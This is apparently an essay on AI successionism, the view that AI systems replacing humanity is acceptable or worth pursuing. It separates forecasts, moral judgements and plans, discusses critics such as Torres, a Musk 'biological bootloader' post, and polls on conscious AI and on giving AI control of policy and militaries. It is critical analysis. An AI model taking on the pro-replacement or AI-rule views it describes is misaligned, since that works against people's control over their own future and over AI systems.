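*The Memetics of AI Successionism* observes that people who find the risks of AI painful to think about may be drawn to ideologies that present replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. That might explain why some people become successionists, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. It also helps explain why they so often conflate three claims: the forecast that AI systems will probably replace us, the moral judgement that this would be acceptable, and the plan to try to bring it about.

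People hold these claims in different combinations. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone at a big AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule everyone permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, though he thought it better than everyone dying. Panickssery thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low and opposes choosing to replace humans. But if human extinction were nearly certain anyway, Panickssery would want to build a worthy successor.

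A forecast that the descendants of AI systems will inherit the future can't show that this would be acceptable or that anyone should pursue it. Everyone's death is inevitable, and we still object to murder. People can also find an outcome acceptable without being committed to pursuing it, as parents may accept that a grown child will emigrate without helping the child leave. A plan to hand the future to AI systems needs the most support, because its defenders must show that the successors would be worthy, that people and AI systems couldn't both have a future, and that a small group is entitled to decide for everyone.

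Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, thinks the label "successionism" hides how many people hold related views. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes people who want new AI systems to displace us from those who want to become the successors themselves, by uploading or merging with machines. Many in the second group say ordinary humans could live alongside them. Torres finds this implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to these superior beings and would take up resources.

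Torres may be right about what would happen, since competition could push people aside even if nobody wished them harm. But someone who wants coexistence and wrongly expects it to last has made a bad forecast, which is different from wanting humanity to end. Alexander doubts that merging would help much. For about ten years, a chess grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing.

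The same confusion surrounds an October 2026 post by Musk, which Torres quotes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, hands control to the operating system, and usually stays on the machine afterwards. The comparison therefore suggests that people will lose control but not that they should disappear, although many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people.

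### What the public thinks

Samuel thinks the average person would probably find the successionists' views repugnant, but says that successionism is no longer a fringe view. The *Wall Street Journal* essay calls it a niche position with influential believers. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he often hears such talk among AI researchers, and agrees that the believers are few but well placed. The views of people who accepted an invitation to discuss worthy successors don't show how common successionism is elsewhere.

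Existing polls cover related questions, but not whether it matters morally which descendants inherit the future. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports on a survey by Yahoo and YouGov, but people can expect AI to destroy humanity without approving of it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed members of the public and AI researchers on how far they agreed with statements about AI systems that have experiences.

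| Statement about AI systems with subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban them | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed | 66% disagreed |
| Governments should regulate them now | 66% agreed | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed |
| Governments should never regulate them | 70% disagreed | 78% disagreed |
| They would be more dangerous to humanity than AI systems without it | 59% agreed, 14% disagreed | 46% agreed, 25% disagreed |

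The last row is awkward for successionists, who want AI systems to be conscious so that the future will be worth something, because most of the public thinks consciousness would make the systems more dangerous. Neither group agreed on whether such systems would behave more morally towards people. Still, fewer than a third of the public wanted a ban on conscious AI.

Young Americans may be surprisingly willing to hand over control to AI. Beliefnet reports a poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group. In the poll, 41% supported giving an advanced AI system authority to control most public policy decisions, while 49% strongly opposed it. Support was 55% among conservatives. A proposal to give such a system authority over the world's largest militaries had 35% support. The sponsor has political aims, and respondents could easily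 have imagined a wise adviser whom voters could dismiss. A person can also want a machine to run the government because they hope to live to enjoy the results, just as people have always wanted better rulers.
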